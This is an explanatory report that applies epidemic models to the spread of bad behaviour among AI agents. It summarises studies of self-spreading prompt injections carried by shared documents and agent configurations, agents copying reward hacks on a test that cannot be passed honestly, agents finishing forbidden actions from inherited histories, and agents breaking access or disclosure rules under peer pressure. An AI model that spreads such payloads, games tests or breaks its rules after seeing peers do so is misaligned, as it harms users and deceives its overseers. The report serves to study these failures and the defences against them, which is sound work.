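A single $q$ and a single $d$ are not enough when a population contains several kinds of agent. A coding agent might expose many colleagues that rarely adopt a behaviour, while a personal assistant exposes a few that nearly always do. Epidemiologists handle this with a *next-generation matrix*, a table with one column for each type of carrier and one row for each type of recipient. Each entry is the average number of new carriers of one type that a carrier of another type produces. In Wu and colleagues' notation, the entry for carriers of type $a$ and recipients of type $b$ is

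$$K_{ba} = \frac{\lambda_{a\to b}}{\gamma_a}\,\mathbb{E}\left[q_{a\to b}\right].$$

The fraction is the reach of a type-$a$ carrier among type-$b$ agents. The second part is the adoption probability, averaged over the forms the behaviour might arrive in, such as an argument or a half-finished action.

If a list $v$ gives the current number of carriers of each type, multiplying it by the matrix $K$ gives the expected numbers in the next generation. After several generations, the mix of types usually settles, and each generation is then a constant multiple of the last. That multiple, the *spectral radius* of the matrix, is the $R$ of the mixed population. The expected cascade size is $\mathbf{1}^{\top}(I-K)^{-1}v$, the matrix version of $1/(1-R)$.

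Calculating spread through a population requires knowing which systems expose which others, and the population's average adoption probability omits this. Four models give 16 combinations of carrier and recipient, including pairs of the same model. Testing each model alone against a human-written attack does not directly measure transmission in any of these combinations.

### When a few carriers do most of the spreading

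An $R$ of 2 is an average, so it could mean that every carrier converts two others, or that one in ten converts 20 and the rest convert nobody. These two cases produce very different outbreaks.

If all carriers have the same expected number of adopters and differ only by chance, the number each one converts follows a Poisson distribution. If some carriers have better opportunities than others, epidemiologists usually use a negative binomial distribution, which has an extra *dispersion* parameter, $k$. The variance of this distribution is $R + R^2/k$, where $R$ is the mean, according to *Low dispersion in the infectiousness of COVID-19 cases implies difficulty in control*. A small $k$ means that a few carriers do most of the spreading, while a very large $k$ makes the distribution nearly Poisson. At $R = 2$, the variance is 2 under Poisson and 6 under the negative binomial with $k = 1$.

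Dispersion changes the chance that a single seed dies out. Call that chance $s$. The line of transmission ends if the seed converts nobody, or if the separate line from each of its adopters ends too. For the two distributions, this gives

$$s = e^{-R(1-s)} \quad\text{(Poisson)}, \qquad s = \left(1+\frac{R(1-s)}{k}\right)^{-k} \quad\text{(negative binomial)}.$$

At $R = 2$, the Poisson equation gives $s \approx 0.20$, meaning that about 20% of single seeds die out. With the same $R$ and $k = 1$, the second equation becomes $2s^2 - 3s + 1 = 0$, whose relevant solution is $s = 0.5$, so half die out. With $k = 0.1$, about 89% die out.

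A tester who plants a behaviour three times and watches it disappear each time may therefore have learned little. With $R = 2$, all three would die out less than 1% of the time under a Poisson distribution, but 12.5% of the time with $k = 1$ and about 70% of the time with $k = 0.1$. A tester could also see a large outbreak and wrongly conclude that $R$ is above 1. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* points out that large outbreaks can occur when $R$ is below 1 if transmission varies enough between individuals.

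Such uneven spreading is common in disease. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* gives a $k$ of 0.16 for SARS, 0.26 for MERS and about 0.1 for the original COVID-19 virus.

### An outbreak through shared documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measures most of these quantities in simulated groups of AI assistants. Each assistant worked for one simulated user and had a private workspace and memory file. The assistants could not message one another, but the users passed documents around and asked their assistants to read, write or edit them.

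The researchers planted one document containing a goal and a request to pass it on. The goals ranged from preferring a brand of soft drink to repeatedly running an attacker's software. Each hop after the first required one assistant to remember the goal and write it into a later, unrelated document, and another to read that document and remember the goal. In the main experiments, an outside service restored the text to its full form as assistants wrote new documents, so these results describe content that barely degrades as it spreads.

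The main test used 36 groups of three to 12 assistants over ten to 20 time steps, with two runs per group for each model.

| Model | Assistants reached | Runs reaching hop 4 | Adoption after reading an affected document | Chance of going one hop deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
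| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The fourth column estimates $q$ directly. It was high for every model, but it does not explain the whole difference in spread. Luna's $q$ was 31% lower than DeepSeek's, while the share of assistants reached was 61% lower. Luna and Kimi were also about half as likely as the other two models to write the goal into a new document, so clean assistants came across it less often. Across the four models, between 18% and 55% of clean assistants' reads were of an affected document. Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains showed the same pattern, and much of the difference arose before the recipient received anything it could refuse.

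The last column gives the chance that a chain gets any deeper, so unlike a reproduction number, it cannot exceed 1. It corrects for chains that were still going when the simulation ended, which happened in 65 of 69 DeepSeek runs.

To follow longer outbreaks, the researchers built three groups of 30 assistants with about 190 tasks each. They planted three documents per group and ran each model once in each group. The goal reached 60–80% of assistants with Luna, 77–97% with Kimi and 90–100% with the other two models. The longest chain had eight hops.

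| Model | *R*, adopters up to step 15 | *R*, adopters in steps 16–30 | Dispersion (*k*) | Generation interval (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 | Over 1,000 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 | 1.18 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 10 |

The *generation interval* is the median time between an assistant's adoption of the goal and the adoptions it causes. Here it mostly reflects how often the schedule gave each assistant a turn.

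$R$ started above the threshold of 1 for every model and later fell below it. For all models together, early $R$ was 1.66, so with random contacts it should fall below 1 once about 40% of assistants hold the goal. At step 20, the share was 28% for Luna and 36–43% for the others, which fits reasonably well. The later values of $R$ are also somewhat too low because assistants that adopted the goal late had less time to pass it on.

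Spreading was uneven. Of the 318 carriers, 53% converted nobody, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of the traceable transmissions. The three biggest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run. With Luna, no assistant converted more than three others, which is why its $k$ is very large.

With these values, the equation for $s$ implies that a single seed would die out about 56% of the time with Luna and 68% with Kimi, even though Kimi's early $R$ is much higher. Kimi's outbreaks would start less often but grow faster. This is only an illustration, since it combines an $R$ from early carriers with a $k$ from all carriers.

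The estimates are also rough because they rest on 19 to 30 early carriers per model. One Kimi assistant converted 19 others, and without it Kimi's early $R$ would be about 1.4. The researchers inferred who had converted whom from the last suspect document each assistant read before adopting the goal. Estimates of $k$ are sensitive to how researchers treat cases at the end of a chain. In *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology*, leaving those cases out raised $k$ about tenfold. However, some unevenness among the assistants seems real, because 43% of those that adopted the goal by step 30 converted nobody.

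The content was also unusually contagious. The researchers searched for a text that would spread in each model, which took 109 trial runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for Luna. For goals that would damage security, the share of runs that reached hop 4 fell from 24% to 8% with Luna and from 76% to 39% with DeepSeek.

### A projection for 40,000 agents

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a much larger estimate. It projects how an attack might spread through 40,000 agents running OpenClaw, the program that Papadopoulos and colleagues imitated. Zhang, Wei and colleagues extrapolated from success rates in tests of a single transmission and did not observe an outbreak of that size.

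The researchers ran 2,250 such tests on five models. A test succeeded if the recipient stored the behaviour in its configuration, acted on it after a restart and passed it on. The success rate was 63% overall and ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5.

The projection assumes that every agent contacts five others per interaction cycle and that 5% of carriers recover in each cycle. Recovered agents can adopt the behaviour again, so the outbreak settles at a level where new adoptions balance recoveries.

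Zhang and colleagues give two reproduction numbers, which differ by roughly a factor of ten. The first is contacts per cycle multiplied by the success rate:

$$5 \times 0.40 = 2.0 \qquad\text{to}\qquad 5 \times 0.84 = 4.2.$$

This is the number of new carriers that one carrier produces in a single cycle. It leaves out recovery entirely. The second divides the rate of spread by the rate of recovery, after converting both from per-cycle changes to continuous rates. For Kimi-K2.5, this gives

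$$\frac{\ln(1+2.0)}{-\ln(1-0.05)} = \frac{1.10}{0.051} \approx 21,$$

and for Minimax-M2.5 about 32. These numbers cover the whole time an agent remains a carrier, which averages about 20 cycles. The second number for Kimi is 21 rather than $20 \times 2.0 = 40$ because, in continuous time, new carriers start spreading the behaviour before the cycle ends. A lower rate is then enough to produce the same growth.

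The distinction matters when an operator cleans up more often. If half of all carriers recover in each cycle, Kimi's first number is still 2.0, but its second drops from 21 to about 1.6. The long-run share of carriers is 1 minus the inverse of the second number, so it falls from 95% to 37% for Kimi and from 97% to 58% for Minimax. If the success rate is the average 63%, half of carriers recover per cycle, and each carrier has only one contact, the second number is 0.70 and the outbreak dies out.

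The second number is closer to the usual meaning of $R$, but it holds only if carriers keep finding clean agents. At five contacts per cycle, a carrier would make 100 contacts in 20 cycles, but one that works with the same ten colleagues would soon run out of clean agents. Neither number is therefore comparable with the 1.3 to 2.1 in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, which counted adoptions in a finite group.

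The recovery rate is an assumption too. In 90 tests, the behaviour remained in the agents' configuration through five restarts, and no agent removed it. The success rates allow up to three attempts per recipient. Kimi-K2.5's rate on the first attempt was 22%, which would make the first reproduction number only 1.1. Zhang and colleagues also expect real spread to be slower than in their tests, because real channels carry other messages and a human might notice.

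When the researchers restricted the commands that agents could run, the share of tests in which an agent carried out the harmful step fell from 71% to zero, but the share in which it passed the behaviour on fell only from 76% to 70%. Confining the agents' file changes to a temporary workspace stopped both, because the behaviour no longer reached the permanent configuration. The researchers found public settings for 14 active deployments, and none used either control.

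### When one exposure is not enough

So far, every exposure has had the same chance of success, $q$. With $q = 0.05$, three independent exposures convert an agent 14% of the time.

In a *threshold model*, an agent adopts a behaviour only after a certain share of its contacts have done so. One carrier among ten contacts may have no effect, while a third or fourth makes the agent adopt the behaviour. Several seeds can therefore start an outbreak that none of them could start alone. Majority-following is a special case in which the threshold is one half. The S-shaped curve that Banerjee and Moghaddas measured is a less abrupt version of a threshold.

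*The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (Feng, Hitz and colleagues, 2025) estimated such thresholds for five language models. The study repeated two experiments in which people had chosen between energy policies or messaging apps while seeing what share of their peers supported or used each option. The models answered the same questions in the role of the original participants, 277 in one experiment and 284 in the other. The models' thresholds were consistently lower than the humans'. Most were low, while human thresholds clustered near both extremes, with some people adopting readily and others hardly at all.

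The researchers then simulated adoption in 18 real social networks. Replacing 20% of the people with GPT-3.5 agents multiplied average support for an energy policy by 1.14 and the number of people switching to a new app by 2.22. GPT-3.5 is very old, but the newer models in the study, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, also had lower thresholds than people. However, the models were answering survey questions, and the simulations kept the networks fixed and gave human and agent approval equal weight. The results show how a difference in thresholds could affect adoption across a network, but they don't show that agents doing real tasks have the same thresholds.

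In the 30-assistant groups of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, adopters rarely needed repeated exposure. Of those outside the original seeds, 90% had read no document known to be affected before the one that converted them. A fixed $q$ describes this pattern fairly well. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, repeated attempts helped, but less than they would have if each had an independent chance of success. Attempts on DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded 54% of the time on the first try and 78% of the time within three. Three independent attempts, each with a 54% chance, would have succeeded 90% of the time, so the agents that resisted once were harder to convert than average.

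### Content that changes and files that stay

Using a constant $R$ also means assuming that the tenth carrier passes on the same thing as the first. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of chains of up to five hops, when the content moved as a fixed file in a shared software package, each hop succeeded 96% of the time and chains averaged 4.8 hops. When agents had to write the content out again, commands softened into suggestions and instructions became vaguer. Each hop then succeeded 74% of the time, and chains averaged 3.0 hops.

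*Share-Borne AI Virus* includes a similar test without the outside service that restored the text. Assistants that remembered the content left it out of 32% of the documents they wrote at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third. The copies they did include were mostly intact, so copies were lost mainly because assistants omitted the content, and less because they reworded it. The second- and third-hop figures come from a few documents and one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

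A calculation based on the first hop would overestimate the spread in both cases, but would underestimate it where drift makes a text more contagious, as in some of Papadopoulos and colleagues' long chains.

Documents cause a different difficulty, because they can outlast the carrier that wrote them. In one of the large DeepSeek runs, a single document converted 14 assistants over 41 time steps. Those 14 and the assistants they went on to convert accounted for 22 of the run's 30 adoptions. In another run, the intended seed assistant read the planted document but never adopted the goal. Three other assistants read the document later and did adopt the goal, and they and their successors made up 25 of the 28 carriers.

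None of the four states represents an affected document. If an operator resets a carrier after an hour but leaves its files in circulation, $1/\gamma$ is one hour, even though those files could later spread the behaviour to far more assistants than the carrier reached before the reset. The reset assistant can also pick up the behaviour again from a file it wrote.

### Networks with clusters

The simple formulas assume that carriers meet new agents at random, which was never quite true of computer viruses. *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses* (Newman, Forrest and Balthrop, 2002) points out that a virus that uses address books follows a network of social connections. In a tight group, a carrier's contacts also know each other, so many exposures go to agents that already hold the behaviour. This slows a behaviour that needs only one exposure, but it can help one with a threshold,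 because several carriers expose the same few agents to it.

Some members of a network are also far better connected than others. A desktop PC might have one connection, while a large server has many. Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani proposed that these differences explain why computer viruses can survive for long periods at almost undetectable levels, according to APS's *Internet Plagues Spread Rapidly*. Agents that share a popular file or message board could be connected in a similar way.

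The large groups in *Share-Borne AI Virus* were about twice as clustered as random networks of the same size. The number of carriers grew by roughly one every two steps instead of exponentially, which the researchers attribute to how often assistants exchanged documents. In the 36 smaller groups, general measures of network structure did not help predict the spread. Across models, the correlation between each measure and the share of assistants reached was between −0.05 and 0.07. The spread depended more on which documents the seed happened to affect and who read them.

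In *Critical Mass*, Jenkins derives theoretical thresholds for population size, network density and communication capacity above which malicious coordination sustains itself. The paper also derives conditions under which one compromised agent causes a whole system to fail. The evidence for the thresholds comes from simulations, and applying them to a real deployment would still require measuring who reads what.

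### Copies that fail together

Most of these calculations treat agents as independent, but a company may run thousands of copies of one model with the same prompt. Suppose again that reach is 8 and the measured adoption probability is 10%. That 10% could mean that every agent has a one in ten chance of adopting any text it reads. $R$ is then 0.8 for every text, and the average cascade is five agents.

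A 10% conversion rate could also mean that one text in ten converts every copy that reads it, while the other nine convert none. The average $R$ is still 0.8, but it is 8 for one text in ten and zero for the rest. The texts with an $R$ of 8 would spread through nearly every agent they could reach. A tester who tries many texts once each on a single agent would measure 10% in both cases.

Real copies of a model fall somewhere between reacting independently and all reacting alike. Anthropic's coding test of Claude Opus 5 pointed towards concentrated weaknesses, but copies do not always react alike. *Share-Borne AI Virus* found during development that its text for DeepSeek-V4-Pro spread well through some of the companies hosting the model and poorly through others. Repeating each text on many copies would separate the two cases, because a text with a true 10% chance of converting each copy would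 convert some of them, while one that relied on a shared weakness would convert nearly all or none.

Shared weaknesses can also be mistaken for spread. If a faulty task leads 50 copies of a model to cheat within the same hour, their records may resemble an outbreak even though no copy read another's work. Counting those cases as transmissions would make the estimate of $R$ too high, and cutting the connections between the copies would not have prevented any of the cases.

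## Do agents that follow the rules alone also follow them in company?

Many do not. In several recent experiments, models that almost never broke a rule when working alone broke it often after seeing another agent do so. The effect varies widely. Claude Opus 5.5 was unaffected in a test where other models were strongly affected, and models that resist one form of influence are often susceptible to another.

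### Seventeen experiments with a faulty test

The coding teams with a shared record of submitted work come from the largest of these studies, in which Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the sample size, analysis and predictions in writing before each experiment. Each session that submitted work counts as one agent, so a team member that worked for three rounds counts three times.

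The problems came from ImpossibleBench, a collection of programming tasks that no correct solution can pass. The instructions forbade the cheat and told agents to write ABORT and explain why if they could not complete the task. To count the cheats, Vaid used a program to flag suspicious submissions, then had language models read every flagged submission and a tenth of the others. The models were not told which experimental condition a submission came from.

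In the live teams, the cheating rate was 94% after an accepted cheat and 4% after only honest work. This gap might exaggerate the influence of the record, because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat probably tempts the next one too. Vaid therefore also planted records containing a real agent's cheat and changed one feature at a time. With no accepted cheat in the record, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, compared with 96% with one and 100% with three. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the rates were 17%, 58% and 68%.

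Luna's starting rate of 44% is far above the 7% for agents working alone, but it matches the rate among single agents told only that passing code is accepted. An accepted example then more than doubled Luna's rate.

The pattern held for every OpenAI model in the study and for two small open models, but not for Claude Opus 5.5. When it could see an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This is good evidence of resistance on this task, but 84 clean trials cannot rule out a low rate of cheating. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model.

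### Rejected cheats still spread

Luna agents were less likely to copy a cheat when the record said its author had been punished, but most still copied it. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent responsible, the share of Luna agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%.

Other edits had similarly limited effects. With the accepted record intact, 81 of 84 agents cheated. The number fell to 74 without the labels and to 68 without the sentence explaining acceptance. Adding a header that the record was for information only lowered GPT-4.1's rate from 86% to 80%. Adding a note that the test was faulty worked better on some models, lowering the rate from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1 and from 61% to 32% for Terra, but only from 95% to 81% for Luna.

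In these experiments, the labels came from an automatic check or from the experimenter. Vaid also tried using another Luna agent as a reviewer that read the code, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. A second Luna agent then opened each record, where the cheat was nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of these 172 agents (34%) cheated anyway. A failure to recognise cheating does not explain this result, because the same model could identify cheats as a reviewer.

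The reviewer stopped bad work from being approved, but the rejected code stayed in the record for others to read. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the copying.

### From neighbour to neighbour

When a team shares one record, every agent can see everything in it. To test whether cheating could spread further, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw only the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. In every network, one planted agent cheated every round and 64 other planted agents submitted honest code.

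On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

The planted cheater had only six neighbours, at most about 3% of the 191 live agents, so most of the 11% must have started elsewhere. Vaid noticed that some agents had cheated before any neighbour did, and ran another experiment to find out why. When agents saw six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record. Team size alone does not explain the early cheating, since only 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256 with an empty record. Seeing a run of honest failures can evidently lead an agent to cheat before its neighbours do, perhaps because it shows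 that the permitted approach does not pass.

On the other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so no cheating spread. These results show that cheating can pass between neighbours over several rounds, but two problems with such different outcomes are not enough to estimate a typical rate. Cheating reached more agents when links were random (34%) than when they were clustered (26%), but the experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

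### What warnings from honest agents changed

Some honest agents in these networks warned their neighbours that the test was faulty. With warnings, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

In smaller teams, where Vaid could vary the circumstances, one warning in the team chat cut the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. When agents were given a record of six teammates, one of whom cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

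These warnings concerned cheats that the record had not labelled as accepted. When the record had labelled a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when it had not. An honest agent's note had little effect when it appeared in the record above that agent's code instead of in the chat. With the note, 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 without it. An honest agent could therefore do much to limit the spread if its warning was easy to notice and arrived before the system accepted the cheat.

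### Learning from agents trained to cheat

Vaid's agents could not pass their task honestly. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested whether cheating also spreads on ordinary coding tasks, which can be solved honestly. They trained two small open models with rewards from a flawed test program until the models cheated regularly. Clean agents, based on 14 models that had not had this training, then saw three, five or ten passing submissions by a trained agent before attempting a different problem. A submission counted as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the flawed tests and failed a stricter check.

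The researchers repeated the test in two other forms. In one, agents whose first submission failed could revise it after seeing the error message. In the other, the trained model wrote a plan, and a clean agent turned it into code. These are the results for selected models with the more contagious of the two trained agents, using ten examples in the first two columns and a single attempt in the last:

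| Model | Cheated on first attempt after seeing code | Cheated while revising a failed attempt | Cheated when given a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 18% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41% | 9% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 44% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 19% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 25% | Not tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 1% | 16% |

The middle column covers only problems on which the first submission failed, so its tasks were harder. Its figures also varied considerably between repetitions, by around 16 percentage points for Opus 4.7. Even so, no single column would predict the others. GPT-5.5 looked immune on its first attempt but cheated in a quarter of the cases where it had to revise. Sonnet 4.6 rarely copied code, and did so less often than Opus 5, but it followed cheating plans more often.

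A rate near zero can also mean that an agent failed to understand the trick. Llama-3.3-70B never copied the trick from ten code examples, but it implemented it for 16% of problems when a plan described it, and for 41% when the planner could revise the plan in response to the results. Hu and colleagues conclude that copying a cheat requires both the ability and the willingness to carry it out. A more capable model could therefore be more likely to copy other agents' bad behaviour, unless its training also makes it less willing to do so.

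The cheat's appearance also mattered. The more contagious agent hid its cheat in a file that resembled ordinary test infrastructure, so other agents could take it for something worth reusing. The other trained agent's cheat was a bare command with no apparent connection to the problem, and Opus 4.7 copied it 19% of the time.

In longer chains, the original cheater had left and each agent saw only submissions from the clean agent before it. Cheating persisted in several of these chains on problems that a model usually failed to solve honestly. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the bare command spread more widely at later hops, while comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive. Among agents that had failed a first attempt, replacing the original examples with ten from the sixth hop raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of cheating from 0% to 38% and Qwen3-235B's from 16% to 79%. The comments may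 not account for the entire increase, because Gemini is much better at programming than the small model that started the chain.

Difficult problems matter because honest solutions crowd out cheats. Hu and colleagues derive a growth factor for the early stage, when cheats are still rare among passing submissions:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta}{u}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of submissions each agent sees, $\theta$ is the chance that it cheats when exactly one of those submissions is a cheat, and $u$ is the rate at which its code passes when it sees no cheats. The share of cheats grows if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1. Suppose an agent sees five submissions and has a 5% chance of copying a single cheat. If its code passes 80% of the time when it sees no cheats, $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.31 and the cheat dies out. If its code passes only 20% of the time, $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.25 and the cheat spreads.

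In Vaid's task, no correct solution can pass, so every accepted solution is a cheat. Those rates of copying are therefore probably near the upper end of what ordinary coding teams would show. Another experiment by Hu and colleagues supports this. A clean agent had to combine submissions from four other agents, one of them a passing cheat, into a final answer. When an honest agent's code had also passed, the final answer was almost never a cheat.

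The same study found a way cheating could reach more agents even if none became more susceptible. Several of the models that assigned tasks to coders chose the trained cheater more often than an otherwise identical clean agent, apparently because its submissions had passed. If the team shares its code, each extra task given to the cheater exposes the other agents to more cheats.

### Does the record give permission or a method?

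An agent that copies an accepted cheat might take the acceptance as permission, or it might just have learned how to pass. Vaid considers both explanations. The difference matters because an operator can withdraw permission by correcting the label, but agents can still read the method afterwards.

The clearest evidence for permission is that single agents often cheated after receiving only the sentence about acceptance, although nobody had shown them a trick. Agents also copied identical code at different rates depending on its label, which a difference in method cannot explain. They often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, but such reasoning can leave out what drove a decision.

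Vaid therefore also looked inside Llama-3.1-8B for the internal activity that appears when the model reads that cheating is allowed. On a scale where 0 is working alone and 1 is explicit permission, a cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the label had an effect. The more informative result is that even the unlabelled cheat scored well above 0.

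Reviewers seem open to the same influence. When Hu and colleagues asked separate agents to check submissions, most accepted more cheats if they knew the code had passed the flawed tests.

Many agents copied cheats without permission, or when told not to, which is evidence that the examples gave them a method. In one of Vaid's experiments, showing single agents a working cheat as an anonymous snippet raised the number of cheaters from 4 to 12 out of 60. Attributing the snippet to a teammate whose work had been accepted did not raise it further. In another experiment, agents copied cheats written by other agents far more often than cheats written by the experimenters (48 against 11 of 84), so the form of the example mattered as well as its approval.

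But Luna hardly needed to be shown how to cheat. It often invented a cheat after reading a single sentence, and in the snippet experiment all the agents that cheated wrote their own code. The example may have reminded agents that an easy option existed. They could also confirm that the option worked by running the visible tests, however the example was labelled. The tricks in Hu and colleagues' experiments were more technical, and some models clearly did need the method spelled out.

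Permission therefore looks like the larger influence when a cheat is easy, and method matters more as the cheat gets harder. Neither explains the cheating alone. If permission were the only influence, reversing the acceptance should have returned cheating to the level of agents that saw no cheat, but it stayed at 68%. Company may also have a small effect of its own, since all 84 agents copied a cheat presented as a teammate's, compared with 72 when the same cheat was presented as their own earlier attempt.

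### Taking over an unfinished job

In both coding studies, an agent picked up a technique and applied it to its own task. Wu and colleagues tested a closer form of inheritance by giving agents unfinished histories. Their 20 scenarios included software releases, medical privacy, refunds and staff identity. In each, the agent could inspect the situation to find out why the action was forbidden, and it had a safe alternative. The inherited histories already contained the results of these inspections, so the recipient could see the evidence against the action. A log outside the agent's control recorded what it did, and only a completed prohibited action counted as harm.

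| Model | Legitimate task | Direct request for the prohibited action | Inherited unsafe history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |

The first column shows how often a model started the harmful action itself, and the last shows how often it continued one that was already under way. Qwen and GLM-5.3 Flash were equally unlikely to start the harmful action on legitimate tasks, but one completed the inherited action more than twice as often as the other. Testing only on legitimate tasks would not have revealed this difference.

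Results from direct requests came closer to those from inherited histories and ranked the four models in the same order, but they still understated the harm for three of the models. In nine scenarios, DeepSeek did no harm under a direct request but did harm under an inherited history, and the reverse never happened. Qwen obeyed almost every direct request, so there was little room for harm to increase under an inherited history.

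With only 20 scenarios and one run of each, a difference of one or two cases is not meaningful. The experiment supports a difference between how often agents start harmful behaviour and how often they adopt it, but the percentages do not transfer directly to a working team because the histories were synthetic.

Wu and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. The recipient may assume that someone has already approved the plan, or it may complete the most natural next step. Correct observations in the history may lend credibility to the forbidden action that follows them. Finally, a ready-made action may itself influence the recipient, and the shortened histories had already provided tentative evidence of this. The main experiment changed all of these factors at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

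A model listed as GPT-5.5, which the researchers reached through a third party, did no harm in 19 legitimate tasks but carried out the prohibited action in 4 of 19 direct requests and 10 of 19 inherited histories. In Hu and colleagues' first test, GPT-5.5 copied almost no code. The third-party service leaves some doubt about which model answered, and the tests differ in most other respects, but the low rate of copying code would have been a poor predictor of how often the model carried out the prohibited action.

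### Example works where argument fails

An agent that resists a colleague's arguments may still copy the colleague's behaviour. The most direct evidence comes from *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, by Laurmaa, an engineer at Check Point, which sells security controls for agents. Laurmaa describes an agent that had to write a report as part of a simulated finance team. The report required a file from a folder that the agent's instructions forbade it to open, so the correct response was to say that it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read updates that the researchers had scripted for ten teammates.

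Violations fell when teammates argued for opening the folder. The rate was 33% at baseline, 11% when teammates insisted that someone had lifted the restriction, 9% when they argued that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and 17% when one asked the agent to return a favour. In reply to one such argument, the agent called the rule "categorical".

In another condition, teammates first agreed to follow the rule and later said they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reasons and did not ask the agent to join them. One reversal raised the violation rate from 33% to 48%. In the main experiment, which had its own baseline, the rate was 44% with no reversals, 74% with four and 98% with eight.

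An argument for breaking a rule mentions the rule and gives the agent something to refuse, and models get a lot of training in refusing. A report that colleagues have opened the folder contains no request, and the agent can treat it as information about what is normal or what has changed. Laurmaa suggests that a reversal is especially informative because it implies the teammate has learned something new. In Vaid's teams, too, the cheater's endorsement added nothing to the effect of its code.

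The experiment does not show whether the change of mind was essential, because Laurmaa reports no condition in which teammates quietly broke the rule from the start. When teammates insisted that the restriction was gone, they also claimed that several of them had read the file, and violations still fell. Either the argument cancelled the effect of the example, or the change of mind caused most of the effect seen when teammates reversed their position.

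This is a vendor's account of one unnamed model in one scenario. The researchers had adjusted the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time, which makes its behaviour easier to shift in either direction. The rise from 44% to 98% is large, and Laurmaa says the team repeated each condition hundreds of times, but the article gives no margins of error. The article also recommends the kind of control that Check Point sells.

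Argument does not always backfire, either. Seoul Shinmun's *승인은 나중에 받자” 부추기자…AI 에이전트, 기밀정보 무단 공개* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at NYU Abu Dhabi, McGill University and elsewhere in which agents could face up to three pressures: a colleague urging them to skip a safety procedure, a memory of past exceptions, and a superior's order to act before approval. Agents disclosed confidential information without permission in 16.5% of cases with none of these pressures, 60.1% with two combined and 50.3% with all three. These figures do not isolate the effect of the colleague's urging, but they make it risky to assume that agents will resist persuasion when something else supports it.

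The agent in the Check Point experiment never cited its teammates as a reason in more than 400 violations that followed a reversal, and in about 90% of them it gave no explanation. However, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recounts that OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face intrusion sometimes wrote that their peers were doing the same. An agent's stated reasons can reveal its peers' influence, but an agent that doesn't mention its peers may still have been influenced by them.

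### Why the ranking of models changes

Other agents' conduct can also make a model more compliant. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation called for suppliers with an environmental certificate, who charged nearly twice as much as the others. Without social pressure, each model's average compliance across different wordings of the rule and different fines was between 43.5% and 89.5%.

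The researchers then added a sentence about another company to the prompt. When the stated fine was small and unlikely, learning that a peer had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 12% to 80%. Learning that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the drop was statistically significant in only two models, Nemotron 3 Super (41 percentage points) and Grok (28). GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model overall, barely responded to a peer's fine. The peers existed only in the prompt, and each condition had at most 25 usable answers per model, so the experiment is better evidence that models respond differently than of how much any one model responds.

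The most damaging pressure was a user's mention of a deadline and did not come from peers. It brought compliance down to 9% or less in every model when the rule was mildly worded and the fine small. Some models resisted more when a user openly claimed the right to override the rule. GPT-OSS-120B followed the rule 67% of the time under that pressure, compared with 9% under the deadline. As in the Check Point experiment, models sometimes resisted an open challenge to the rule more than a circumstance that made breaking it seem sensible. Neither safety benchmarks nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted how a model would respond.

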